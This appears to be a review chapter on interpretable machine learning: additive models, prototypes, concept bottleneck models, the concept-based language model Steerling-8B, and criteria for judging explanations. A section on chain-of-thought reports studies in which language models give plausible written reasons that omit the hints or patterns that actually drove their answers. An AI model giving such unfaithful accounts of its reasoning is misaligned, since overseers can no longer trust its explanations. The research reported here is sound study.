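Each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve that shows how much one feature contributes to the score at each of its values. The last sum is optional and covers chosen pairs of features. The link function g converts the prediction to the scale on which the contributions are added, such as log-odds for a probability. Linear and logistic regression are special cases in which every curve is a straight line.

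Early GAMs used splines, which are smooth curves made from short polynomial pieces. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) build each curve from many small decision trees, and neural additive models use a small neural network for each feature. A plot of the curve contains everything the trees or networks contribute, so a reader does not need to follow them. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) calls such plots an exact description of how a GAM computes its prediction.

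Suppose the lender fits a GAM for the log-odds of default, with a constant of −2.0 and these curves:

| Debt as a share of income | Contribution | Time in current job | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.3 | 6 months | +0.6 |
| 30% | −0.1 | 2 years | 0 |
| 60% | +1.2 | 5 years | −0.4 |

For a local explanation, the reader finds the height of each curve at the person's own value. If Ana's debt is 60% of her income and she has been in her job for six months, her score is −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 = −0.2, which gives a 45% probability of default. For a global explanation, the reader looks at the whole curve. Debt makes little difference up to 30% of income and a lot after that. Ana can also use the curve to see that cutting her debt to 30% would lower her predicted risk to 18%, while cutting it further to 10% would lower it only to 15%.

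The heights need a fixed reference point. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. If the lender raised the debt curve by 0.5 and lowered the employment curve by 0.5, Ana's contributions would become 1.7 and 0.1, and her short employment would seem almost irrelevant. Centring prevents this by shifting each curve so that its average over the training data is zero and moving the difference into the model's constant term, as *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) describes for neural additive models. A height of zero then means the average contribution in the training data. The difference between two points on one curve does not depend on centring, so it is safer to quote than a single height.

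Some methods also reduce each curve to a single importance score. Zhang and colleagues describe a common one, the average distance of the curve from its mean over the training data. A feature that strongly affects the predictions for a few people can still score low, so a ranking by this score can't replace the plots.

Pairwise terms are harder to read. Software usually displays them as heatmaps, with one feature on each axis and colour for the contribution. They also make the split between terms ambiguous again. For example, the lender's policy could give one point for a missed payment and one point for having both high debt and short employment, and refuse anyone with at least one point. Part of the pairwise term can then move into separate terms for debt and employment without changing any total. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*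 (2025) refers to a standard remedy called purification, which moves as much of the pairwise term as possible into the single-feature curves. If all four combinations of debt and employment are equally common, purification turns the pairwise term into a constant of 0.25, contributions of ±0.25 for each feature and an interaction of ±0.25. This makes the split unique, but it is harder to understand than one point for having both.

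### Different curves at the same accuracy

A plotted curve is exact for its own model, but another model can predict equally well with a different curve. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) trained nine kinds of GAM on ten classification datasets. The four best were within 0.2 percentage points of each other in average AUC. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, a spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a variant of the EBM showed almost none. The risk predicted by the spline model also rose steeply with the length of a defendant's stay, whereas a third method's curve was flat.

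Some of these differences come from how the algorithm chooses features. The standard EBM takes the features in turn, so each one can explain some of the remaining error. The variant always picks the most useful feature next, so weaker features that overlap with stronger ones have little left to explain. The variant's flat curve for race is poor evidence that race is unrelated to the outcome, because correlated features may have absorbed the effect. Chang and colleagues recommend the standard version for finding bias.

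Other differences come from the shapes that each algorithm can fit. In intensive-care data, the EBM showed a sudden dip in the risk of death where a measure of oxygen uptake equaled 332. Staff usually did not take this measurement for healthier patients, and the missing values had been replaced with the average, 332. The spline could not fit such a sharp dip and became distorted between 300 and 600. The EBM also showed dips in risk near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds.

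Chang and colleagues also tested the algorithms on data whose true curves they knew, and the results favoured jagged curves less clearly than these examples seem to. To make this data, they kept the real features and generated new outcomes from a fitted GAM. Each algorithm tended to do best when the outcomes came from a model of its own kind. When the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based methods still produced an abrupt jump at 225. A jump is a good reason to investigate the data, but it may also be an artefact of the algorithm.

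Related features make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which the outcome depended directly on three features, then replaced one of them with an earlier variable that had helped produce it. The test error barely changed, from 0.528 to 0.539, but the model now had a curve for a feature with no direct effect. They call it concurvity when a curve of one feature can be approximated by a sum of curves of the others. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that suppressor variables can also produce misleading curves, and extends activation patterns to GAMs to correct for them.

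Later work has addressed parts of the disagreement. The method in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (2024) has a single best solution, so repeated runs on the same data give the same curves. The choice of method still matters, since the three methods compared in that paper produced curves of different smoothness. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends computing the whole set of accurate, simple models and letting people choose among them, and reports that algorithms can now compute this set for GAMs with few features. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (November 2026) noted that nobody had yet formally measured the structural stability of such models, and set out to do so.

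### How hard it is to compute reasons from a sum

A list of contributions does not directly show which features were enough for a decision. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, studied how hard it is to compute that and other explanations for GAMs without pairwise terms. Their method for finding a shortest sufficient reason is easy to follow on Ben's scorecard:

1. For each feature, work out how far the total could fall if that feature changed. For Ben, this is two points for the missed payment and one each for debt and employment.
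2. Free the features one at a time, starting with the smallest possible fall, for as long as the total must stay at or above the threshold.

Ben starts with four points. Freeing debt could lower his score to three, and freeing employment as well could lower it to two, which still means refusal. Freeing the missed payment too could lower it to zero, so the missed payment has to stay fixed and is, by itself, the shortest sufficient reason. Finding a shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard for decision trees, so this kind of explanation is easier to find for a sum than for a tree.

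The method depends on finding the highest and lowest points of each curve. This is easy if each feature has only a few possible values, because a computer can try them all, and for splines, because a formula gives their extremes. But if the features are continuous and the curves come from neural networks or boosted trees, even checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is intractable in the worst case. This result probably has limited practical importance for EBMs, since fitting them normally includes sorting features into bins. Bassan and colleagues recommend such binning to avoid the intractability.

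It is also hard to determine whether a feature can ever change a decision, even when features have short lists of possible values. For example, if a scorecard awards 4, 4 and 1 points for three conditions and declines applicants with 4 or more, the single point never matters, because the other two conditions give totals of 0, 4 or 8. This is easy to see with three features, but no known method is fast for every large scorecard. An applicant could therefore receive a correct list of points that includes a condition with no influence on anyone's result.

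### Equations

Most GAM curves have no short formula, so readers have to rely on the plot. *BAM* (2026) argues that such free-form curves can be difficult to interpret on their own, and restricts each curve or pairwise term to a compact formula. Readers can then write the explanation down, calculate with it and see exactly what it implies beyond the range of the data.

Symbolic regression drops the additive structure as well, so its formulas may multiply, divide or nest the features. Body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, is a familiar formula of this kind, although people devised it by hand. Someone 10% taller at the same weight has an index about 17% lower, whatever that weight is. But the difference in index points depends on the weight, so no sum of one curve for height and one for weight can reproduce the index. An equation can express this interaction in a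 single line, whereas an additive model would need a heatmap.

Lumadjeng and colleagues study equations in which a single product serves as both the classifier and its explanation. The score is

z(x) = α · x₁^β₁ · x₂^β₂ · … · x_m^βₘ,

and the logistic function converts it to a probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the exponents act as the weights of a linear model on logged features. If α is positive, a positive exponent means that the feature raises the risk and a negative one means that it lowers it. In their loan-default equation, interest received has an exponent of 1.19, so doubling it multiplies the score by about 2.3.

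That reading has two complications. The method first rescales every feature to a fixed positive range, so "doubling" refers to the rescaled value, not to an amount in pounds or dollars. Also, when α is positive, z is always positive, so the logistic function gives every borrower a probability above one half. The score can still rank borrowers by risk, but the lender has to choose a separate threshold to make decisions. The full equation also multiplies all 42 features together, so Lumadjeng and colleagues simplify it into shorter rules and scorecards.

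Choosing an equation need not reduce accuracy. Across 137 regression datasets, EBMs and symbolic regression performed best among the interpretable methods that Billa and colleagues compared. The study did not test symbolic regression on classification, where the other methods had no stable ranking across 79 datasets.

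## Explanations as examples, concepts and text: nearest neighbours, prototypes, concept models and language models

The formats so far work best when each feature means something to the reader, as debt and employment do. A single pixel or word fragment does not, so developers of image and language models often explain predictions through examples, named concepts or written text. These are easier to recognise than weights on pixels, but most rely on a component that people cannot interpret, such as a learned measure of similarity or a concept detector.

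### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour model finds the k stored cases most similar to the new one and takes a vote among their outcomes. Listing those k cases explains the vote exactly, because no other stored case contributed to it.

The lender could replace the tree with such a model, storing the other seven possible applicants and setting k to three. Three stored applicants differ from Ana in one feature. The lender declined Ben, who has all three features, and approved the other two, one with only high debt and one with only short employment. The vote is two to one, so this model would approve Ana, whom the tree declined.

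The neighbours alone do not show why they counted as nearest. If the lender counts a difference in payment history half as much as any other difference and sets k to one, Ben becomes Ana's closest match and the model declines her. Units can have the same effect as weights. If a model adds differences in pounds and years, a £1,000 gap in income outweighs a 50-year gap in age. A full explanation therefore includes the similarity measure as well as the neighbours. The neighbours may also be real people whose files the lender cannot show to Ana.

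### Counterfactuals

Under the lender's tree, the two approved neighbours are also Ana's counterfactuals. For an input x, a model f and a measure of distance d, the closest counterfactual is the changed input x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

If d counts the features that change, both of Ana's counterfactuals are at distance one, and the definition does not choose between them.

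Exact amounts usually break such ties, but which change is closest may depend on the units. Suppose debt above £8,000 counts as high, less than 12 months in a job counts as short, and Ana owes £9,000 and has worked for 10 months. If d adds up pounds and months, working two more months has a distance of 2 and repaying £1,000 has a distance of 1,000. If the lender records debt in thousands of pounds, the repayment has a distance of 1 and becomes the closer change. Dividing each feature by its typical spread removes the dependence on units but makes the answer depend on the dataset, as with standardised weights.

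Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual by running the changed case. Confirming that no closer counterfactual exists is harder, because software often has to search complex models by trial and error. The closest change may also be impossible to make. Ana can repay debt, but she can only wait for her employment to lengthen, and an unconstrained search might suggest that she become younger. A counterfactual also describes only one way to get a different result. If Ana's letter mentions only the debt, she will not learn that staying in her job would also be enough. Researchers have not agreed on how to weigh these considerations. In a 2024 review listed by Dembinsky and colleagues, Bayrak and Bach collected 66 measures for counterfactuals alone.

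### Prototypes

For images, distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to similarity, so models compare numbers that a neural network has computed from the pixels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) built a classifier on this idea, ProtoPNet, which they described in *This Looks Like That*. It learns a set of prototypes for each class, such as the head or wing of a bird species, and classifies a new image in four steps:

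1. A neural network divides the image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. For each prototype, the model finds the patch at the smallest distance r.
3. It converts that distance into a similarity score, ln((r² + 1) / (r² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, and a patch with r² = 1 scores 0.7.
4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class.

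During training, the method periodically replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training image, so people can look at it. If an image scores 4.0 for a cardinal's head and 1.5 for its wing, and both weights are one, the cardinal class gets 5.5 points. The explanation shows the image's patches, the training patches they match and the points for each match, which add up exactly to the class score, as in a scorecard.

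The sum does not explain why two patches are close. A person who sees two red heads side by side will probably assume that colour or shape produced the match, but the network may have responded to texture or image quality. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) made a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's belly by adding noise too faint for people to notice. Compressing an image could also change its similarity scores, even though the image looked the same. A prototype model therefore shows exactly how it combined the similarities, but people can easily misread what each one means.

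### Concept bottleneck models

Named concepts avoid some of this guesswork. A concept bottleneck model predicts in two stages:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ).

Here g turns an input x, such as an image, into a score for each named concept, and f turns those scores into the predicted label ŷ. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of melanoma detection, where the first stage looks for dots or streaks on the skin and the second predicts melanoma from them. A doctor can check whether the image really shows streaks and whether streaks raise the predicted risk.

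The lender could use the same design to read scanned bank statements and payslips. A network would check each application for a missed payment, high debt and short employment, and the scorecard would turn the results into a decision. If the network misreads Ana's payslip and overlooks her short employment, she gets one point and is approved. A clerk who notices the error can set that concept to "yes", which raises Ana's total to two and changes the decision to "decline".

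Researchers call such a correction an intervention, and it also tests the model. If the second stage uses the concepts as people understand them, replacing wrong concept values with correct ones should make the predicted labels more accurate.

Skirzyński and colleagues ran this test on computer-generated robots of two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. The researchers set a rule that determines each robot's type from its body parts. They trained the models on different sets of concepts. The table shows the standard concept bottleneck model's accuracy before and after they corrected all the concepts it was uncertain about.

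| Source of the concepts | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts an annotator would list from a sample of robots | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, with an image-and-text model (CLIP) labelling the robots | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

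An ordinary neural network reached 88%, so the concept model was more accurate only when it had the right concepts and a person to correct them. With the annotator's list, it failed mainly on the 40% of test robots whose type of foot did not appear in the training data. Even after a person corrected every listed concept, it classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others, because a person cannot correct a concept that is not on the list.

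The quality of the corrections matters too. A language model and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections recovered 42% of the possible gain in accuracy and the language model's recovered 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

### Leakage

In the last three rows of the table, correct information made the model worse. The likely cause is leakage, where concept scores carry information beyond what the concepts' names imply. Suppose the lender's network scores applicants with high debt at 0.91 if they are under 30 and at 0.97 if they are older. Both scores mean "high debt", but the second stage can use the difference to separate the two age groups. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) shows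 a model that predicts whether a person is male and whose score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two forms of leakage. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it and Y the label. Task leakage means that

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage between concepts means that the representation of one concept contains more information about a different concept than the true value does.

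Skirzyński and colleagues tested for leakage with a control that rounded each concept score to the "yes" or "no" it already implied. This corrected no errors, but accuracy on the automatically generated concept sets fell by about as much as it had after real corrections, because the models had been relying on the exact scores. Accuracy also fell after corrections on two real datasets.

Other measures of leakage do not require interventions. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. Starting with the least relevant, it compares how well the learned scores and the true values predict the label. A leakage score of zero means the learned scores never predict it better than the true values. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*,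 estimate the extra information directly. They tested their measure mostly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate.

A hard bottleneck, which passes only "yes" or "no" to the second stage, removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc way to limit the information passed on. A hard bottleneck does not stop the network from outputting "yes" for the wrong reason, such as a basketball shirt. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept as a list of numbers, which leaves more room for leaked information. In the robot experiments, corrections barely affected their accuracy on automatically generated concepts, because the procedure intervened on only about 5% of the robots. Stable accuracy after intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model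 does not leak.

### Whether some leakage is acceptable

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. A model that can use only the listed concepts cannot identify reptiles well if nobody has listed "scales". Espinosa Zarlenga proposes letting extra information through but keeping it separate from the concepts. During training, the method replaces the concept scores with their true values and penalises the model if it still gets the label wrong. This pushes the second stage to use the corrected concepts as well as the extra information.

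On a bird dataset with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed values identified species with 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to prevent leakage. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally accurately, and corrections worked well on both. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two leak-free models from different training runs. Without the extra training term, the overlap fell to 2.0.

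These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that leak-free models with incomplete concepts cannot fully explain their predictions either, but this is less convincing. Such a model's concepts omit much of what distinguishes the species, but they still determine its output, so a reader can work out the prediction from them, which isn't possible when the sum includes 500 unnamed values. For a bird-watching app, the extra accuracy is probably worth that loss. A lender has more reason to reject the unnamed values, since they might reveal an applicant's age or sex. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

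### Steerling-8B

Language models involve the same choice on a larger scale. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls a design intrinsically interpretable if its readable components are part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. Backpack models, for instance, give each word several fixed "sense vectors" and predict by adding them up with non-negative weights. Gao and colleagues also include models with an unnamed side channel, though they regard these models as giving up some fidelity for capability.

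The largest such model with named concepts is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They first had a language model tag millions of text passages. They grouped the nearly 14 million distinct tags into clusters, then merged and named the clusters to get 33,732 concepts. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 1.35 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), with concept labels for each passage.

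Like other language models, Steerling-8B turns the text into a list of numbers, h, at each position and uses it to score every possible token. Before the scoring step, a concept layer splits h into

h = k̂ + û + ε.

Each concept has its own vector and an activation between zero and one. The term k̂ is the weighted sum of the named concepts, and û is the same for about three times as many concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual ε is whatever is left. Since the last step is linear, the score for a token y splits in the same way:

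score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y,

where W_y is the list of output weights for y. If "goal" scores 10 points, for example, the explanation might attribute 5 to named concepts such as "football", 4 to unlabelled concepts and 1 to the residual.

The split would be exact even if the concepts were badly chosen, because the residual is defined as the remainder. The share that the concepts account for is more informative. Madsen and colleagues calculate it by dividing the absolute contributions of the named and unlabelled concepts by the total that includes the residual. This share averaged 0.876 before instruction tuning, which trains the model to answer requests, and 0.893 after it. The share for the named concepts alone is lower if the unlabelled ones contribute. In the "goal" example, the combined share would be 0.9, but the named concepts would account for only 0.5.

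Removing the residual would automatically raise the measure to 1.0, but when Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model, it reduced capability too much. Instead, they randomly switched the residual off during training to reduce the model's reliance on it. They also limited each prediction to 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts.

The names seem reasonably good. In a study of 100 concepts, people saw only the words most typical of each concept. They judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and to be incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people rated the fit of the automatic names at 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names written by other people. But a name that fits can still be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues point out that a "sports" concept might also encode gender, in which case its contribution to the score would be correct but the label would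 omit part of what the concept represents. Their measure of overlap between the named and unlabelled parts also rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning, so the two had become harder to separate.

Steering is the counterpart of correcting a concept by hand. A user adds a concept's vector during generation to make the text express that concept. At the end of the main training run, about a third of concepts never activated, no matter how strongly the researchers added them. Further training with steering examples raised the average score for expressing the concept from 1.07 to 1.25 and the score for text quality from 0.97 to 1.06, both on a scale from 0 to 2. On the earlier version, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 for expressing the concept and 1.59 for text quality, so steering produced more of the concept but worse text.

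### The cost of the concept layer

To estimate how much the concept layer reduces capability, Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of small models, one with the layer and one without, across a thousandfold range of computing power. The reduction was small and stayed constant with scale. The concept measures also tended to improve in larger training runs. From the small models, they predicted a validation loss (average prediction error) of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual value was 2.72.

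This is good evidence that the penalty does not grow steadily with scale, at least within the range tested, but weaker evidence about its exact size. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This put the smallest concept models at an unusual disadvantage, so the improvement with scale probably looks steeper than it is.

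The table compares average benchmark scores with those of open models released between 2023 and early 2025. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
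| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B scored about 6 points below the average of the other models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction tuning, the gap was about 12 points. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in training data and methods. They show that an interpretable language model can be useful, but not yet that it can match the best opaque models of its size.

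Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. It finds them through a separate index after producing the output, whereas a nearest-neighbour model uses its stored cases to make the prediction. Madsen and colleagues say that this retrieval does not show which passages influenced the output.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Most language models have no concept layer, but they can write out intermediate steps before their answer, which is called a chain of thought. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model might calculate that the third side is 13 cm and then add the sides to get 30 cm. The model generates each token from the text before it, so the written steps can affect the answer. However, the architecture does not guarantee that the steps affect the answer, or that they include everything that does.

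Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that such text is not enough to explain a model without further checks. They set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Causal relevance: changing a step would affect the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer results from the stated reasoning rather than from a hidden factor.
- Completeness: the text includes every critical cause, though not every internal calculation.
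- Soundness: the steps meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logical correctness.

Barez and colleagues count all four conditions as necessary for faithfulness, including the last, soundness. But they acknowledge that a model can itself reason badly, so by their definition an accurate record of bad reasoning would be unfaithful. It is clearer to treat soundness as a property of the reasoning rather than of the explanation.

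However, their case does not depend on that condition. In one experiment they cite, researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The models often picked that position for new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, without mentioning the pattern. In another experiment, the prompt contained a suggested answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Models can also make an error in one step and use the correct value later without noting the correction. For example, a model may calculate a triangle's third side as 16 but then add the correct value, 13.

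Researchers who examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a subtler mismatch. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with more exact calculations. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is a valid way to add the numbers but not how the model had added them.

To check whether other researchers take this problem into account, Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the text reflecting the model's actual reasoning. The share was 40% among medical papers, although there were only 35 of those.

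The strongest evidence that written explanations are informative comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). It tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helped other language models predict its answers to similar questions. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote them. Explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. Chains of thought gave similar results.

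These findings are compatible because an explanation can describe most of what drives a model's answers and still omit one important influence. If a language model writes that it declined Ana because of her debt, a reader may correctly predict that it will decline other people in debt, but the explanation could leave out that her postcode also counted against her. Prediction tests measure how informative explanations are on average, whereas hint tests check for a particular omission. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* itself reports highly misleading explanations from GPT-5.2.

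The task matters as well. Barez and colleagues discuss evidence that models need the written steps to solve some difficult problems, in which case the text is part of the computation. They accept that a chain of thought can then be useful for monitoring, even if incomplete. It is less likely to help with a simple loan decision, which a model can probably reach without writing anything down.

A lender that uses written explanations should therefore treat them as hypotheses to test. It could resubmit Ana's file without the debt and see whether the decision changes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking a model for an explanation may alter its decision, and that the same prompt can produce different outputs. The lender would therefore need to use the same request for both versions of the file and run each several times. If the decision usually changes to "approve", the debt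 mattered. To find out whether the postcode also mattered, the lender would have to vary it separately, even though the written explanation doesn't mention it.

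## Deciding which properties an explanation must have

No explanation can have every desirable property at once, so someone has to decide which properties matter most. A refusal letter that reads "you did not meet our criteria" is very short, and perfectly stable if every refused applicant gets the same words, but Ana learns nothing from it about the lender's model. Researchers have published many lists of properties to choose from, and each list reflects the purpose it was written for.

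### Where the lists came from

William Swartout and Johanna Moore (1993), in *Explanation in Second Generation Expert Systems*, set five requirements for explanation in expert systems, which are programs that reason with rules supplied by human specialists. They wanted explanations to be faithful to the program's reasoning and easy to understand, and the program to have enough knowledge to answer users' questions. They also wanted explanations that did not take much extra work to build or slow the program down.

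Other researchers at the time were extracting rules from trained neural networks. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, Andrews and colleagues (1995) wanted these rules to be understandable, accurate, faithful to the network and consistent, by which they meant reproducible. Craven and Shavlik (1995) measured fidelity as the average agreement between the explanation's predictions and the model's. Subhash and colleagues treat several newer measures as versions of that formula. Accuracy was a sensible requirement because people could use the extracted rules in place of the network. Most later lists omit it because it concerns how well predictions match the world.

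Ras and colleagues (2018), writing about deep networks, divided interpretability into clarity and parsimony. Markus and colleagues kept that division in their survey for health care and also divided fidelity into soundness and completeness. In their terms, an explanation is clear if it gives a single rationale that stays similar for similar cases. It is sound if it is true of the model, and complete if a person could work out the output from it.

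### Three syntheses

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 361 papers from twelve computer science conferences. To classify how the papers evaluated explanations, they drew up twelve properties in three groups:

- Content: correctness (nothing but the truth about the model), completeness (the whole truth), consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations), continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations), contrastivity (why this outcome and not another) and covariate complexity (how hard the features and their interactions are to understand).
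- Presentation: compactness (size), composition (format and organisation) and confidence (whether the explanation includes accurate information about certainty).
- User: context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with what the user already believes) and controllability (whether the user can correct or interact with the explanation).

The list is still in use. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of classifiers for time series, chose its measures from it.

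Subhash and colleagues considered only properties that a formula can express, and arrived at four: robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity. Homogeneity means that explanations are equally good for different groups of people. Suppose a surrogate matched the lender's model for 98% of men and 80% of women. Its average fidelity would look acceptable, but an auditor who relied on that average could miss how the model treats women. Subhash and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their approach unifies the twelve properties into four, because several of the twelve, such as confidence and controllability, do not fit under any of the four. They leave uncertainty to the field that already studies it, and they leave properties that depend on the reader to studies with people.

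Dembinsky and colleagues wanted to classify measures that a computer can apply without human participants. Two of their seven properties, parsimony and plausibility, concern how people receive an explanation. The other five are technical: coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. They include efficiency, which reflects Swartout and Moore's concern with speed, although Nauta and colleagues had excluded speed because a slow explanation can be just as good as a fast one. Dembinsky and colleagues leave out controllability and composition because they consider neither measurable without users, but Nauta and colleagues list measures for both that need no user study. Users may also need a property that is hard to measure. Ana, for example, might care more about being able to ask a follow-up question than about how many seconds the lender's software took.

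### How the lists line up

Words in the same row of the table are near-synonyms. A dagger marks a word that researchers also use to mean something else.

| What is judged | Markus and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the content is true of the model | Soundness | Correctness | Fidelity† | Fidelity† |
| Whether anything important is missing | Completeness† | Completeness† | Fidelity† | Fidelity† |
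| How much there is to take in | Parsimony | Compactness, covariate complexity | Compactness | Parsimony |
| Whether similar cases get similar explanations | Clarity | Continuity | Robustness, sensitivity† | Continuity |
| Whether repeated runs agree | – | Consistency† | – | Consistency† |
| Whether models with identical outputs get the same explanation | Soundness | Consistency† | – | Left out deliberately |
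| Whether it fits what people expect | – | Coherence | Rejected | Plausibility |
| Whether it separates this outcome from others | – | Contrastivity | – | Plausibility |
| Whether quality is equal across groups | – | – | Homogeneity | – |
| Whether every case gets an explanation | – | – | – | Coverage |
| Speed, and the range of models covered | – | Left out deliberately | – | Efficiency |

For consistency, Dembinsky and colleagues require only that a method give the same explanation each time it is run on the same model. Nauta and colleagues use a broader meaning, under which a method that sees only inputs and outputs should also explain two models in the same way if they make the same decisions, as the lender's tree and scorecard do. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this broader requirement because two models can agree on every prediction but reach it by different reasoning.

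Nauta and colleagues also describe "fidelity", the rate at which an explanation's predictions agree with the model's. They classify it as a measure of completeness, though other researchers would probably expect to find it under correctness.

Sensitivity is the most troublesome property because it can be a fault or a strength. Subhash and colleagues usually use the term for unwanted change in an explanation, as when a trivial edit to Ana's file produces a different reason. But when researchers run a test that replaces a model's learned weights with random ones, a good explanation should change a great deal. Markus and colleagues describe a third use, in which a feature must receive a non-zero attribution if changing it from a reference value changes the prediction.

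Subhash and colleagues argue that plausibility is not a property of explanations at all. If an explanation looks wrong, either it misrepresents the model, which is a failure of fidelity, or the model itself is at fault and the explanation correctly shows this. The pneumonia model from Lipton's example supports them, since "asthma lowers the predicted risk" looked absurd but described the model correctly. Nauta and colleagues keep coherence on their list but insist on evaluating it separately from correctness. An implausible explanation is a good reason to investigate, but anyone who selects explanations for plausibility will tend to discard the ones that reveal a bad model.

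### Whether completeness is part of fidelity

"Completeness" has at least five meanings in this literature:

- Gilpin and colleagues, as Markus and colleagues note, use it for what most authors call fidelity.
- For Markus and colleagues, it means enough information to compute the output for a given input.
- Nauta and colleagues divide it into reasoning-completeness, which is how much of the model's internal working the explanation describes, and output-completeness, which is how well it accounts for the model's outputs.
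- In work on feature attributions, it often means that the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the prediction for a reference case.
- A measure for concept models uses it for how much of the model's accuracy the concepts alone can recover. Subhash and colleagues object to the name, because the measure detects missing concepts but not irrelevant ones.

An explanation can be complete in one sense and incomplete in another. Here, "decline" is 1, "approve" is 0, and the reference case is an applicant with no warning signs. If Ana's list of attributions gives 0.5 each to high debt and short employment, it adds up to 1, exactly the difference between her result and the reference. Markus and colleagues would still count the list as incomplete because it leaves out how the features combine.

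Dembinsky and colleagues treat completeness as part of fidelity. They argue that an explanation misrepresents the model whether it omits an important feature or includes an irrelevant one, and that tests have difficulty telling the two faults apart. Ana's case partly supports this. Suppose her letter gives all three features as reasons, including a missed payment that never happened. One common test resets the named features to harmless values and checks whether the decision changes, which it does. Another keeps the named features, resets everything else, and checks whether the decision stays the same, which it does. The letter passes both tests despite the false reason. Resetting one feature at a time would reveal the error, because resetting the payment record alone doesn't change the decision.

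A letter that lists only high debt has the opposite fault: it passes the first test but fails the second, because debt alone does not lead to refusal. Applying both tests therefore distinguishes the two faults in this case.

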